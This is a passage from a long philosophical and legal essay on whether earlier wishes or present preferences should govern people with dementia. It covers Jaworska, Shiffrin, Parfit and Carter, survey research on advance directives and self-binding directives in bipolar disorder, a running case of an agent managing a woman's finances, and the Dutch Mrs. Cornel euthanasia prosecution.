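Dworkin's threshold combines the ability to have convictions with the ability to act on them in complicated real-life circumstances. Agnieszka Jaworska separated these abilities in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She argued that people with dementia can still form critical interests, and that they have the capacity for autonomy as long as they can value things. In her view, earlier wishes should govern only once that ability is gone.

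Valuing is more than wanting. Ruth may want a second biscuit, but if the craving passed, she would not feel that she had lost anything or think less of herself for going without. Carter lists three differences in Jaworska's account: we think we are right to value what we do, our sense of our own worth is tied to what we value, and we think the result matters even if we don't experience it. Jaworska adds that people can usually give some reason for what they value, so others can argue with them about it.

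The agent can look for signs that Ruth values the choir and does not merely enjoy Thursday evenings. She might be ashamed when she misses a rehearsal, say that a town needs somewhere to sing for people who can't read music, or want the choir to carry on after she is too ill to go. She can value the choir without having a view about her life as a whole or remembering what they sang last week.

Jaworska thinks that an impaired person who does value what she is asking for keeps her authority, and that the agent's job is to supply the abilities she has lost. The agent works out what she can afford, sets up the payment and keeps track of it.

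Helping someone act on a value is different from doing whatever she says. If Ruth says "give them all of it", the agent should consider what else she values, such as staying in her own home, and choose a sum that allows for both. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaworska makes a similar point about people who have never had capacity, who may value something without being able to see that it would ruin other things they value. Sending the wire would not help Ruth act on a value either.

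Jaworska's view does not always favour prolonging life. One of her examples, which Franklin-Hall discusses, is Mr. O'Connor, a deeply religious man who used to find any thought of withholding life-saving measures unacceptable. He gradually lost most of his beliefs to Alzheimer's disease. After his wife died, he said in his grief that he was ready to die. If this reflects what he now values rather than a passing mood, then on Jaworska's account his readiness to die takes priority over the faith he has lost.

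Carter suggests that Dworkin might respond by comparing dementia to a powerful hallucinogen, since both alter the mind. Someone on the drug may announce new values with complete sincerity, and we would not treat them as really hers. But the drug wears off, and holding a value steadily for months is much better evidence that it is hers than announcing it during one night on the drug.

Franklin-Hall's stronger objection is that a threshold makes the old values count either too little or too much. Ms. Henderson always gave part of her income to her church and meant to continue for life, but because of dementia she no longer understands why. On Jaworska's view, whether that commitment still counts depends on whether Ms. Henderson values anything else, such as her garden. It is hard to see why valuing her garden should affect whether the commitment counts, particularly if the donations would not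 interfere with anything she now cares about.

The threshold also makes old interests disappear and come back. Suppose that Ms. Bell stops caring about the heirlooms at 85 but still cares about other things, and that by 88 she cares about nothing. Keeping the heirlooms in the family would not be part of her good at 85 but would be again at 88. Likewise, Ruth's education fund would lose its claim on her money while she loved the choir and regain it if she stopped caring about anything. An agent who foresaw this might have to save now for an interest that Ruth does not currently have. Franklin-Hall avoids this by considering each value separately, so that Ruth's love of the choir is a reason to support it but does not cancel her interest in the fund.

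### Getting one's way

Ruth may eventually be unable to say or show why the choir matters, but still choose the blue cardigan, tea instead of coffee, or a seat in the front row. Seana Shiffrin thinks these choices also deserve protection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she thinks a central point of autonomy is to let people control their own experiences by acting on their choices. In her view, anyone who can still do this has a claim to do it, even if their choices express no considered values. *Advance decisions in dementia* similarly defends a right to present autonomy because of the "sense of liberty" it provides.

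A defender of Dworkin can accept that this matters but hold that the ability to live by one's values matters far more. The earlier self had that ability, so her wishes should win in a conflict. But Ruth no longer uses that ability, and she uses the simpler one every day. It is miserable to have other people decide everything, and having once managed a household does not make it less so.

Because Shiffrin's argument is about control over experience, it is strongest when the choice and the experience are close together. It gives Ruth's agent a very good reason to get her to rehearsal on Thursday when she asks to go. It gives much less support to a monthly standing order that she doesn't notice. If Ruth enjoys giving, the agent could let her hand the treasurer a cheque, and the argument would then support the gift too. But it would support a $30 cheque about as well as a $300 one, and the smaller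 cheque would leave most of the money for her granddaughter.

The wire gives her hardly any control of this kind, since its result would be the opposite of what she is choosing.

### Is she the same person?

One could argue, more radically, that Ruth is not bound by her instruction because she is no longer the person who wrote it. According to the philosopher Derek Parfit, the stages of a life are tied together psychologically, by memories, intentions, beliefs and desires that carry over from one time to another. These ties can be strong or weak, and Parfit was willing to describe distant stages of a life as "other selves". Dresser argued that if hardly any ties remain between the person who signed a directive and the patient, there is no particular reason why that person, rather than anybody else, should decide what happens to the patient. David DeGrazia later discussed this as "the someone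 else problem".

In an example of Parfit's, a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years means to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to, because the man who begs will be only his "corrupted later self". Parfit thinks that when her husband later asks for her consent, she could plausibly believe that he cannot release her from the promise, because she made it to someone else. Dresser asks why, if the young man no longer exists, a promise to him should outweigh the strong interests of the husband she has now. Even if the two men are different people, we still have to decide which of them she should listen to.

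Dworkin thought that someone with dementia remains the same person rather than being replaced by a new one. DeGrazia points out that someone could lose the abilities that make her a person and still exist, because we may not be essentially persons. For example, we might be conscious minds of a simpler kind, which can outlast those abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that, on a psychological view of identity, such a drastic change could still produce a new individual. This is more plausible for the last stage of dementia than for someone like Ruth, who presumably still has many ties to her earlier life.

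Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock accept, for the sake of argument, that a new individual has appeared, and ask whether that individual is a person. If she is, nobody else may take over her affairs. If she isn't, they think the earlier person has "something like a property right" over her successor, much as people have some say over what happens to their corpses. But unlike a corpse, a patient who has lost the capacities of a person may still be frightened or in pain. Even ownership of a conscious creature has limits; a dog's owner, for example, may not let it starve.

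The identity argument, which is meant to release Ruth from her old instruction, also causes problems when the decision is about money. If present Ruth is a new person, the savings belonged to someone else, and it is not obvious that she may give $300 a month of them to a choir, or even live on them. The agent would not be hers either, because someone else appointed him.

McMahan reaches part of the same conclusion without claiming that dementia creates a second person. On his account of time-relative interests, severe dementia leaves the earlier and later selves with little reason for *prudential concern*, the special concern people have for their own past and future. A conflict between them is then like a conflict between two individuals. DeGrazia replied in 2005 that an earlier self can have strong reason to care about the later one if she sees that stage as a true part of her life story.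 In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Jaworska objects that this makes rational self-concern partly a matter of choice. Seeing a neighbour as part of his life story does not give a man a prudential reason to dread the neighbour's toothache.

If the later self is still a person, her rights favour letting her present interests control her treatment. If she is no longer a person, McMahan gives priority to the earlier self, but Jaworska would compare how much is at stake for each self. Suppose a woman once mildly preferred to die if she became demented, because she did not want to complicate things for relatives she cared little about. That preference is a poor reason to end a life she now enjoys.

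Weaker prudential concern makes less difference to the education fund than to Margo's directive, which was about how her own life should end. Ruth wanted her grandchildren to go to college, and she could want this just as much without feeling any connection to the woman she would be at 79.

### Which preferences are really hers?

Carter proposes that the decision-maker ask whether each preference, old or new, is authentic, rather than treat these cases as contests between autonomy and welfare. Carter adapts this test from the philosopher John Christman, who counts a desire as authentic if the person would not deeply repudiate it on reflection. Christman had in mind people who can reflect for themselves, without pathology or manipulation. Carter lets the decision-maker reflect for someone who can't, using what she says, how she behaves and what seems to make her happy.

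The purpose is to protect people from domination, meaning exposure to someone else's arbitrary will. An agent inevitably has power over a person with dementia. Carter holds that this power is not arbitrary if the agent uses it in line with the person's own understanding of her interests.

The answer then depends on which version of the patient the agent imagines reflecting. Carter chooses the patient as she is today, but able to reflect. Her dementia is permanent, so Carter sees no point in asking what she would think without it. Temporary states are different. An alcoholic who gave his partner the key to the wine cooler and now craves a drink will probably repudiate the craving once it passes. Margo's contentment is lasting, so Carter would overrule a directive whose only purpose was to spare her a life with dementia.

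The test relies on imagining a Margo with advanced dementia who can compare her directive with her present life, but such a Margo is as impossible as a cured one. If she could make that comparison, she might also begin to care again about the shape of her life as a whole. Carter admits that this is conceivable but sets it aside because nothing in Margo's behaviour suggests that she has such a concern now. That is a sensible rule about evidence, but it means that the imagined reflection adds very little, and in practice the agent is mostly asking what she steadily wants and enjoys.

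Carter is more helpful on directives that rest on several reasons. Suppose Margo refused resuscitation partly because she did not want to prolong her dementia, and partly because resuscitation is violent and unlikely to work on someone frail. Her happiness undermines the first reason. But nothing suggests that she now minds pain less, so the refusal should stand.

Ruth's agent can check her instructions in the same way. If she wrote the rule about strangers because she hated the thought of being cheated, she evidently still does, since that fear is why she wants to send the wire. In that case the rule is still authentic, but her wish to send the money is not. If she directed her spare income to the grandchildren because she could think of nothing else she wanted it for, that reason no longer holds now that she wants it for something else.

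Carter and Franklin-Hall will often agree, but not about Mr. Amato, another of Franklin-Hall's examples. He has Alzheimer's disease and is reasonably content in a care home, where he walks around half undressed. The staff let him, because he doesn't seem to mind. He used to consider privacy and propriety part of living with dignity. On Carter's test, his old preference looks inauthentic because his settled disposition has changed. Franklin-Hall thinks he may still have an interest in being dressed. Most of his old friends would probably agree, and with a little tact the staff could keep him dressed without distressing him. Carter's test misses something if it gives them no reason to do this for his own sake.

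The two accounts also disagree about the choir if the granddaughter needs the money and Ruth can no longer understand why that would matter. Carter's test favours the choir, because it is what Ruth steadily wants. Franklin-Hall's agent has to imagine what the earlier Ruth would want if she watched a rehearsal. If she had cleaned offices at night to put her daughter through university, she would not let the granddaughter leave college over $3,600. But she would also see how happy her later self was in the choir, and know that she was about to become that woman. She might well ask the treasurer whether the choir could manage with $50 a month.

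## Do people want their earlier wishes to bind them?

An agent who has to imagine what the earlier Ruth would have wanted may well guess wrong, but researchers can ask people who are still well whether their wishes should bind them later. Their answers cannot show whether Dworkin or Dresser is right about Margo, but they bear on Dworkin's argument that respecting autonomy means respecting what a person decided. Someone who writes "no treatment" may not mean "even if I ask for it later". If she didn't mean that, an agent who refuses her later request because of what she wrote is enforcing a decision she never made.

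### Deciding for yourself and for someone else

In *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues (2024) gave 1,445 American adults a story in two parts. In the first part, a healthy person thinks about losing much of their mental ability and then developing a physical illness that will kill them without treatment. The treatment causes some discomfort and has a good chance of working. The researchers randomly assigned participants to imagine themselves, their best friend or a stranger called Robin in this position. Participants chose the earlier wish, for or against treatment, if the story was about themselves or their friend, but the researchers picked Robin's at random.

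Participants then watched thirty seconds of time-lapse nature video, to suggest that many years had passed, and read the second part. The person is in their 70s and has Alzheimer's disease. They have lost many memories, generally don't recognise their family, and have the illness they once thought about. They now want the opposite of their earlier wish. Some participants read that the person asked emphatically, and others that they asked consistently but without insisting. The study had a 3 × 2 × 2 design, with three possible patients, two earlier wishes and two ways of asking.

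Participants decided whether the person should get the treatment and whether the person was still their "true self", psychologists' term for who someone is deep down.

| Whose treatment | Earlier wish | Followed the later request | Thought the true self persisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Treat | 64% | 59% |
| Stranger | Don't treat | 78% | 75% |
| Best friend | Treat | 63% | 62% |
| Best friend | Don't treat | 77% | 70% |
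| Participant's own | Treat | 54% | 53% |
| Participant's own | Don't treat | 59% | 51% |

In every group, most participants followed the later request. Fewer did so when they themselves were the patient than when Robin was. The difference was 10 percentage points if the earlier wish was for treatment and 19 if it was against treatment. Whether the patient was a best friend or a stranger made almost no difference. The gap between self and others appeared with both wordings of the later request, although the researchers had expected it only with the emphatic one.

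The last row is Margo's case, with participants deciding about themselves. They had said they would not want treatment, and then had to decide what should happen if their future self was happy and asked for it. Of these participants, 59% would have treated that future self and 41% would have held to the refusal. In John Davis's terms, these answers are resolution preferences. An agent who had only the words "no treatment" could not have told which group the writer belonged to.

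Toomey and colleagues reasonably warn that relatives may underestimate how often a patient would have wanted the earlier wish to prevail. But an agent who always followed the earlier wish would go against the majority in every row of the table, and one who always followed the later request would go against more than 40% of the people deciding for themselves. It is better to ask people while they can answer than to rely on either rule.

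A weakness in the design limits what we can conclude from the overall deference. To keep the story believable, the researchers made the person cheerful when they asked for treatment and depressed when they refused it. A participant who chose treatment may have been following the request, or may just have thought that a happy life was worth saving. The moods were the same in all three versions, so they don't explain why people treated themselves differently. Choosing their own earlier wish doesn't explain it either, since participants also chose the friend's, and the friend's results look like Robin's. The difference is modest, though, and accounts for less than 3% of the variation in participants' answers.

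### The true self

Toomey and colleagues report that a 2023 experiment by Brian Earp and colleagues had already linked these decisions to the true self. Participants in that experiment decided for a patient with dementia who lacked capacity, not for themselves. Of those who thought the patient was still their true self, the overwhelming majority followed the patient's current preference over the advance instructions.

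The 2024 results are less uniform. Participants who thought the true self persisted were more inclined to treat a patient whose earlier wish was to refuse treatment, whoever the patient was. If the earlier wish was for treatment, this belief was linked to treating only when the patient was a stranger.

*The True Self and Decision-Making Capacity* (Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless suggests that participants seemed to treat a decision's fit with the true self as both necessary and sufficient for respecting it. That is too strong, because the experiments didn't find this link for friends or for oneself. Causation could also run the other way, since someone who wants to grant a request has a reason to say that the person making it is still herself. The experiments do support the claim that many people without philosophical training don't treat capacity as decisive. They seem to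 care about something like the authenticity that Carter wanted decision-makers to look for.

Toomey suggests in *Capacity and Medical Decision-Making in First- and Third-Person Perspectives* that people are stricter with themselves because they know their own true self from the inside, or think they do, and so feel able to tell when a future version of themselves has lost it. They have no such knowledge of a stranger and may cautiously presume that the stranger's true self is still there. *A qualitative study of true self judgments, epistemic access, and medical decision-making* (2025) tested this by coding the explanations that participants in the 2024 experiment had written. Participants deciding for themselves more often appealed to what they felt they knew directly about who they were, while those deciding for others relied more on rules of thumb, such as that a preference someone expresses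 is probably authentic, or that clearer thinking reflects the true self better.

These explanations fit Toomey's idea, but people's accounts of their own reasons are not always accurate. A participant also has inside knowledge only of who she is today, which doesn't help her much in predicting who she will be with Alzheimer's disease. Perhaps people also feel freer to be hard on themselves than on others, as when a man skips lunch to finish his work but would not make a guest skip it.

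### What younger participants cannot tell us

The participants were between 18 and 51, with a median age of 34. The researchers limited recruitment to people aged 50 or under (at least one turned out to be 51) because the story asked people to picture their 70s as a distant future. The results therefore reflect what fairly young people think about a disease that most of them would not face for decades, if ever. Their views may not be the same at 75, after a diagnosis, or after nursing a spouse through the same illness, and the experiment can't tell us whether they will be. Researchers also can't check these views later by asking participants who have developed dementia whether they were right.

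There is a little evidence about older people. Toomey and colleagues say that Toomey's 2021 study of seniors also suggested that people care less about capacity than about whether someone is still truly themselves. But the 2024 participants were a convenience sample, and the earlier wish in their story was spoken, with no signed document. Participants might have taken a signed wish more seriously.

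The only decision considered was also a medical one, with a life at stake. Someone who would let her future self change her mind about antibiotics might be much less willing to let her future self give $38,000 to a stranger on the phone.

### Do earlier wishes last?

A directive also loses authority if its author changed her mind while she was well and never updated it. Estimates of how often this happens depend partly on how researchers count such cases.

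*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found that in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences about end-of-life care stayed the same. Preferences to go without a treatment were more stable than preferences to have it, which is mildly encouraging for anyone relying on a written refusal.

Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reached a gloomier conclusion from 25 newer studies covering 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences.

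The two reviews disagree less than they seem to. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if she changed her answer even once, and they used the highest figure when a study reported several. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional interview. A patient asked seven times has more chances to waver than one asked twice, and she counts as having changed even if she wavers in a bad week and then returns to her old view.

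Some of the changes look like wavering or mistakes. In individual studies, changes of preference were associated with depression, hopelessness, psychological distress and a poor understanding of the illness. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. An agent who learns that a principal changed her mind should find out what she believed when she changed it, as he would with the wire.

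The most reassuring figures come from *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018), which followed more than 5,700 people in the Netherlands who held advance directives. Most belonged to a right-to-die association, and the rest to a Christian patients' association whose standard document asks doctors not to end life deliberately. After an illness, a bereavement or another major event, about 97% of both groups said their preferences were the same or had grown stronger.

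People with such different convictions were equally steady, but the figure is probably too high for the general public. Only 7% of Dutch people had a directive, and those who join an association to get one presumably hold firmer views than most. Van Wijmen and colleagues also asked people whether they had changed their minds instead of comparing their answers over time, and people may not notice a gradual change in themselves. In each eighteen-month period, between 6% and 10% of the right-to-die members who had been through such an event altered their directive or made a new one.

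A person's general aims may last longer than her views on particular treatments. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail older people rated the importance of several things up to three times over 24 weeks. At least 80% gave stable answers about being comfortable, staying independent and supporting those close to them, but only 61% did about extending their lives. Murali and colleagues, however, found that broad goals changed about as often as specific preferences.

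There is the least evidence about people a little older than Ruth. In *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025) found 40 studies of how older people's preferences change, but few of the participants were over 80. They also found that most of the research covered particular therapies and provided little information about what mattered most to people.

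Even so, agents should not ignore old documents. A seriously ill patient who has changed her mind can say so, and her doctors can write it down. If she later gets dementia, an old document may record a view she had already given up. Its date matters, and so does any evidence that she reread it and still agreed with it.

### Predicting life with dementia

Dresser, along with Vulliermet and Kenis, worried that healthy people expect dementia to be worse than it is. If they do, even a stable refusal may rest on a mistake. But Rowen, Mulhern and colleagues (2015) reported a result that suggests the opposite in *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values*.

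Interviewers read eight descriptions of life with dementia to 78 members of the British public and 71 people with mild dementia. Each description covered how cheerful, frustrated and lonely someone was, and how much they worried about their memory and about making themselves understood. The interviewers used *time trade-off* to find how many years in full health each person thought would be as good as ten years in the state described. The patients gave lower values than the public to all eight states. For the mildest state, the public's average answer was equivalent to about 9.6 years and the patients' to about 8.2. For the worst, the public's was equivalent to 1.9 years, while the patients on average rated it slightly worse than being dead.

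So it isn't always true that healthy people are too pessimistic. However, the interviewers didn't tell the public that the survey was about dementia, so the results leave out whatever dread the word itself causes. The patients were also judging hypothetical states, many of them presumably worse than their own. (The interviewers doubted that 13% of the patients had understood the task, but leaving out people whose understanding they doubted made no noticeable difference.)

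People usually sound more positive when they rate the life they have. Rowen and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which patients rated their own health higher than the public rated a description of it. *Health-related quality of life in people with predementia Alzheimer's disease* includes a Canadian study in which people with dementia rated their own health at 0.86 on average, where 1 is full health, and others answering for them put it at 0.62. It is hard to know which rating to believe, because the patients may not have noticed some of their problems, and the others may have been reporting how they would feel themselves. Descriptions also mostly list what has gone wrong and leave out the ordinary things a person with dementia still has, such as lunch, the radio and a visit from the neighbour.

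Better information might make directives more reliable. In a trial at clinics in Boston, researchers gave 200 people aged 65 or over a spoken description of advanced dementia, and showed about half of them a video as well. Six weeks later, according to MDedge's *Alzheimers video affects care preferences*, 29% of those who had only heard the description had changed their preferred level of care, compared with 6% of those who had also seen the video. The video group's choices were more stable, but not necessarily better informed about most of the disease. A film of somebody in the last stage could fix in people's minds the same frightening picture that Vulliermet and Kenis complain about, and they would learn very little from it about what life is like for someone like Margo.

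### How a self-binding directive works

Some people decide in advance that others should overrule them. They can give a *self-binding directive*, which is an instruction to be followed even if the person later objects. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero of the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song without steering his ship onto the rocks, so he has his men tie him to the mast and tells them not to release him, however much he begs.

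These directives are best established in psychiatry. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) describes them as a way for people to consent in advance to involuntary admission and treatment during a future crisis. Suppose Daniel has bipolar disorder and has had three manic episodes. Each time he stopped sleeping, felt marvellous, refused his medication and gave away money he needed. Now that he is well, he wants his doctors to step in sooner next time.

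Daniel writes the directive while he has capacity, preferably with a clinician who knows his history. Somebody should record that he had capacity when he signed, because he may dispute this later. Louisiana requires a clinician to certify capacity for directives about mental health treatment, but not for those about physical health. Daniel then states what should trigger the directive, such as four nights with hardly any sleep followed by large gifts, and which treatments he agrees to.

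When those signs appear, a clinician has to check that they are real and that Daniel has lost the capacity to decide about treatment. Ideally, this would be someone other than his wife or the doctor who helped him write the directive, since both may already have made up their minds. In the Netherlands, which has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008, a court must authorise the compulsory treatment.

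If Daniel then objects, the staff go ahead anyway, within the limits he set. That is the purpose of the document, so an objection made during the episode can't be enough to revoke it. But he must be able to revoke it at some point, or he would be bound for life by what he thought at 35. The natural rule, which Dworkin applied to the Jehovah's Witness, is that Daniel can cancel his decision whenever he has the capacity to make it. Where the law doesn't recognise such directives, doctors can treat him against his will only under their ordinary powers, and the document is at most evidence of what he wanted.

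Timing is the hardest part. Daniel wants help early, before he has emptied his account, but on the second sleepless night he may still have capacity. If he does, doctors who force treatment on him are overruling someone entitled to refuse. Some writers would allow this, either because the directive expresses his long-term values or because the risk is high enough. Others treat capacity as a matter of degree. A more modest solution is to have the early signs trigger an assessment and to allow compulsory treatment only if it finds that he has lost capacity. He might then get help a day or two later than he hoped.

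### What people with bipolar disorder think

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey sent to the mailing list of a British charity. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed it, 77% thought a self-binding statement was definitely or probably a good idea. The figure was 82% among the 565 who gave usable reasons for their answer, but people who were unsure were less likely to explain their answer, so 77% is the better estimate.

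Nearly nine in ten of the supporters who gave reasons said that illness distorts their thinking. Fewer mentioned practical benefits, such as a lower risk of suicide. Most of them seemed to see the distortion as a clear break from their normal thinking, and assumed their directive would apply only once they could no longer decide well. One already had such an arrangement with mental health staff and wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

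Many respondents had experience of what they were being asked about. Of those who gave reasons, 62% had been in hospital for their mental health, and 34% had been detained there at least once. Detention was more common among supporters (36%) than opponents (25%), although there were only 65 opponents.

Even so, the survey probably overstates support. Fewer than 6% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and the question opened with the claim that some people think self-binding statements are a good idea. The question was whether others should respect an advance care plan that the person no longer agrees with while ill, and it did not mention force. Some people who said yes may have been thinking of a plan that spares them a drug they hate.

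The 65 opponents also had serious reasons. Of these, 26 thought that what they want when unwell is still valid. One said that mania made them happy and productive, and suspected that a psychiatrist would try to get them to agree in advance to have it treated along with their depression. Another was afraid of being controlled by relatives. Whoever helps someone write a directive like this should therefore see them alone at some point and ask which episodes they want to end.

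The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has called for an end to all involuntary treatment, though it also supports advance planning. Gergel and colleagues argue that their survey counts against a blanket ban, since many people with bipolar disorder want the option of requesting compulsory treatment in advance. The survey does count against a blanket ban, but it does not support binding the people who said no, so self-binding has to remain each person's choice.

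### Directives for dementia

A person can do something similar in a directive about dementia. *The Limits of Advance Directives in Maintaining Autonomy* (Kollisch, Santulli and Bernat, 2021) describes the Dartmouth Dementia Directive, in which people say where they want to live and what medical care and feeding they want at each stage of the disease. The person filling it out can also ask others to follow the directive even if she later says the opposite, or ask her agent to consider her past wishes but decide according to the circumstances at the time.

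A clause like this records how a person wants conflicts between their earlier wishes and present request resolved, and Toomey's results suggest that people will choose differently. Ruth's instructions contain no such clause, although she presumably wanted the call to her daughter even if she felt sure on the day that she didn't need it.

Writing the clause doesn't ensure that anyone will act on it. Kollisch and colleagues point out that self-binding directives are established in psychiatry but untested in dementia. In their main example, a person asks in advance that nobody feed her once she has advanced dementia, but later she seems hungry. Families have disagreed about whether to feed someone in this situation, and some nursing home staff refuse on grounds of conscience to follow such an instruction.

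Dutch attitudes to euthanasia show a similar gap. Kollisch and colleagues report that 60% of Dutch people surveyed thought euthanasia should be available to people with dementia who had asked for it in advance, but that fewer than a quarter of physicians were willing to perform it. It is easier to approve of a rule than to carry it out on a patient who doesn't understand what is happening, so anyone asking an agent to do something similar should first find out whether the agent is willing.

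### Endorsing it afterwards

Daniel's directive has an advantage over Margo's because he will recover and can then say whether his doctors were right to overrule him. There are few studies of people's later views of their own involuntary treatment, but Gergel and colleagues report that a substantial proportion thought it was justified.

His later endorsement helps justify binding him partly because it tests his prediction. After each episode, he can see how the directive worked and, if he is appalled, rewrite it before the next one. He had also been through mania three times when he wrote it, so he knew what it was like. Margo, by contrast, wrote hers about a condition she had never experienced and would not recover from.

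It also makes his doctors answerable to the man they overruled, because they know that in a month he will be able to ask them why they held him down. Anyone who withheld Margo's antibiotics would never have to explain that decision to her.

A mistake would also harm Margo far more than Daniel. If she was wrong, she loses the rest of her life. Daniel would lose only a few unpleasant weeks if he was wrong to ask for treatment, because treatment should give him back his ability to decide.

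A patient's later approval is not enough to justify treatment they refused at the time. If a treatment itself caused every patient to feel grateful, their gratitude would not justify it, so Daniel's approval counts only if he has recovered his judgment and feels free to complain. Patients who feel most wronged may also avoid psychiatrists and surveys afterward, so surveys may overstate approval. And if Daniel still has capacity when he refuses, his doctors can't overrule him just because they expect him to thank them later. Dworkin made the same point about the Jehovah's Witness of sound mind.

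People with dementia can sometimes give a weaker endorsement. Many still have capacity in the mild stage, and someone who reads her directive a year after her diagnosis and signs it again knows more than she did when she was well. She still has to predict what the later stages will be like, but if she now thinks life with dementia is better than she expected, she can still change the directive.

The state that produced an impaired person's request may also be temporary, even if her dementia is permanent. A principal whose medication clouds her thinking for an evening may be able to judge the agent's decision the next morning. A principal who was deceived may be able to judge it once she learns the truth. If the agent delays the wire transfer and the "fraud investigator" turns out to be a thief, Ruth may well be glad. The agent can tell her what happened and ask whether she wants him to do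 the same next time. If she says yes, he should write down her answer and the date, since she may not remember giving it.

He can't expect anything like that if he refuses the choir. There is no sign that Ruth's love of singing will pass like a manic episode or prove false like the investigator's story, and she is unlikely to become again the person who might have thanked him for protecting the education fund.

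## What has the law done when a patient's words contradict an advance directive?

Courts have seldom had to choose between a patient's directive and what she wants later, because many of the patients in right-to-die cases, like Karen Quinlan, could express nothing. Two exceptions, one Dutch and one Canadian, concerned women with advanced Alzheimer's disease who had written that they did not want to go on living in that state. The Dutch courts cleared a doctor who had acted on one woman's directive, while the Canadian courts refused to make a nursing home follow the other's.

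### Mrs. Cornel's directive

In April 2016 Marinou Arends, a geriatrician at a nursing home in The Hague, ended the life of a 74-year-old resident with severe dementia. In *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, Wijsbek and Nys (2022) defend what Arends did and call the resident Mrs. Cornel, a pseudonym.

Mrs. Cornel's mother had spent twelve years in an institution with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's. After her own diagnosis in 2012, Mrs. Cornel signed a printed euthanasia form and added a clause about dementia in her own words. She wanted euthanasia while she was still "passably conscious" but could no longer live at home with her husband, and she definitely did not want to go into an institution. In January 2015 she replaced the first sentence of the clause with one asking for euthanasia "when I deem the time is right". She also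 changed the ending to refer to euthanasia "at my request", according to Buijsen (2022) in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*.

These changes caused most of the later dispute, because someone with severe dementia can't judge when the time is right. Wijsbek and Nys plausibly suggest that Mrs. Cornel may have been adapting her directive to the policy of the Royal Dutch Medical Association, which at the time required patients to confirm their wish before a doctor gave the drugs. A geriatrician had told her about this requirement. Buijsen thinks her reason for the changes remains a mystery.

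The printed part of the form also covered a later change of mind. By signing, she accepted that a doctor might act on her request when she might have decided differently if fully conscious. This is close to a self-binding directive, though she may have thought less about the printed text than about what she wrote herself.

During 2015 she often said at home that she wanted to die, "but not now". She told her general practitioner several times that she would want euthanasia if she had to go into a nursing home, but never asked the GP to perform it. She moved into the home in March 2016. She had taught nursery school and seemed to mistake the other residents for unruly pupils. She hit and bit the staff when they intervened, cried a lot, and banged on doors at night looking for her husband.

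The patient told the nurses about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But Arends asked her three times whether to help her die, and she never said yes, once answering that this would be going too far. Her medical record also contains replies like "not now, it has not gotten that bad yet", and one doctor thought she seemed cheerful when he saw her.

Arends observed Mrs. Cornel for a month and consulted two independent doctors before going ahead. She did not tell Mrs. Cornel what was about to happen. Arends put a sedative in her coffee, injected more, and was giving the drug that induces a coma when Mrs. Cornel half rose. Wijsbek and Nys write that her son-in-law gently laid her back, while DutchNews.nl (2020) reports that he pushed her down. Arends took the movement for a reflex, and an anaesthetist later agreed.

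### What the Dutch courts decided

Euthanasia is a crime in the Netherlands unless a doctor meets six requirements and reports the death. For instance, the patient's request must be voluntary and well considered, and her suffering must be unbearable, with no prospect of improvement. If she can no longer express her will, a written directive can take the place of the request.

The committee that reviewed the death accepted that Mrs. Cornel had been suffering unbearably. But it found her two dementia clauses incompatible, and thought that Arends should have erred on the side of caution and should have stopped when Mrs. Cornel had to be held down. A disciplinary board added that people with dementia keep a right to refuse euthanasia, and criticised Arends for not trying to discuss her plan with Mrs. Cornel. The board reprimanded Arends, and an appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning.

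Prosecutors then charged the doctor, in the first such case since the law took effect in 2002, though they asked for no punishment. The district court cleared her in 2019. The judges reasoned that if Mrs. Cornel had to choose the moment herself, her directive would only announce a request she might make later, and the evidence showed she meant more than that. They also held that the law did not require a doctor to ask such a patient to confirm her wish, since that would defeat the purpose of writing it down.

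In April 2020 the Supreme Court upheld this ruling and quashed the disciplinary warning. Doctors may interpret a directive using all the evidence of what the patient intended, according to the court's own summary (Supreme Court of the Netherlands, 2020). However, the patient must have specifically asked for euthanasia if advanced dementia left her unable to express her will. Buijsen adds that if she has no serious physical suffering, she must also have made clear that she would find the dementia itself unbearable.

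What a patient says after losing capacity does not automatically withdraw her directive, but it can prevent euthanasia if it shows that she is not in the condition the directive describes. Suppose a woman wrote that life in a nursing home would be unbearable, but she settles in and tells everyone she likes it there. Her remark is good evidence that she isn't suffering unbearably, so her doctor is not allowed to perform euthanasia. For the same reason, a Dutch doctor could not lawfully end the life of someone as contented as Margo.

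On this approach, the statement "it has not gotten that bad yet" should matter a good deal, because it concerns what the doctor has to establish. Arends told the disciplinary board that she would have gone ahead even if Mrs. Cornel had said she did not want to die, which is hard to reconcile with treating a patient's words as evidence. In Arends's favour, Mrs. Cornel was visibly distressed for much of the day, and everyone Arends consulted agreed that the suffering was unbearable.

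Buijsen objects that only a deeply comatose patient is literally unable to express her will. But under that reading the provision would apply to hardly anyone, since a patient in a deep coma is unlikely to be suffering unbearably. His human rights objection is more persuasive. The European Court of Human Rights has held that a state must prevent people from ending their lives if they have not decided freely and with full understanding. The Dutch judges did not discuss how this applied to directives, although the procurator general had raised fundamental rights.

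### What Dutch experts and doctors do now

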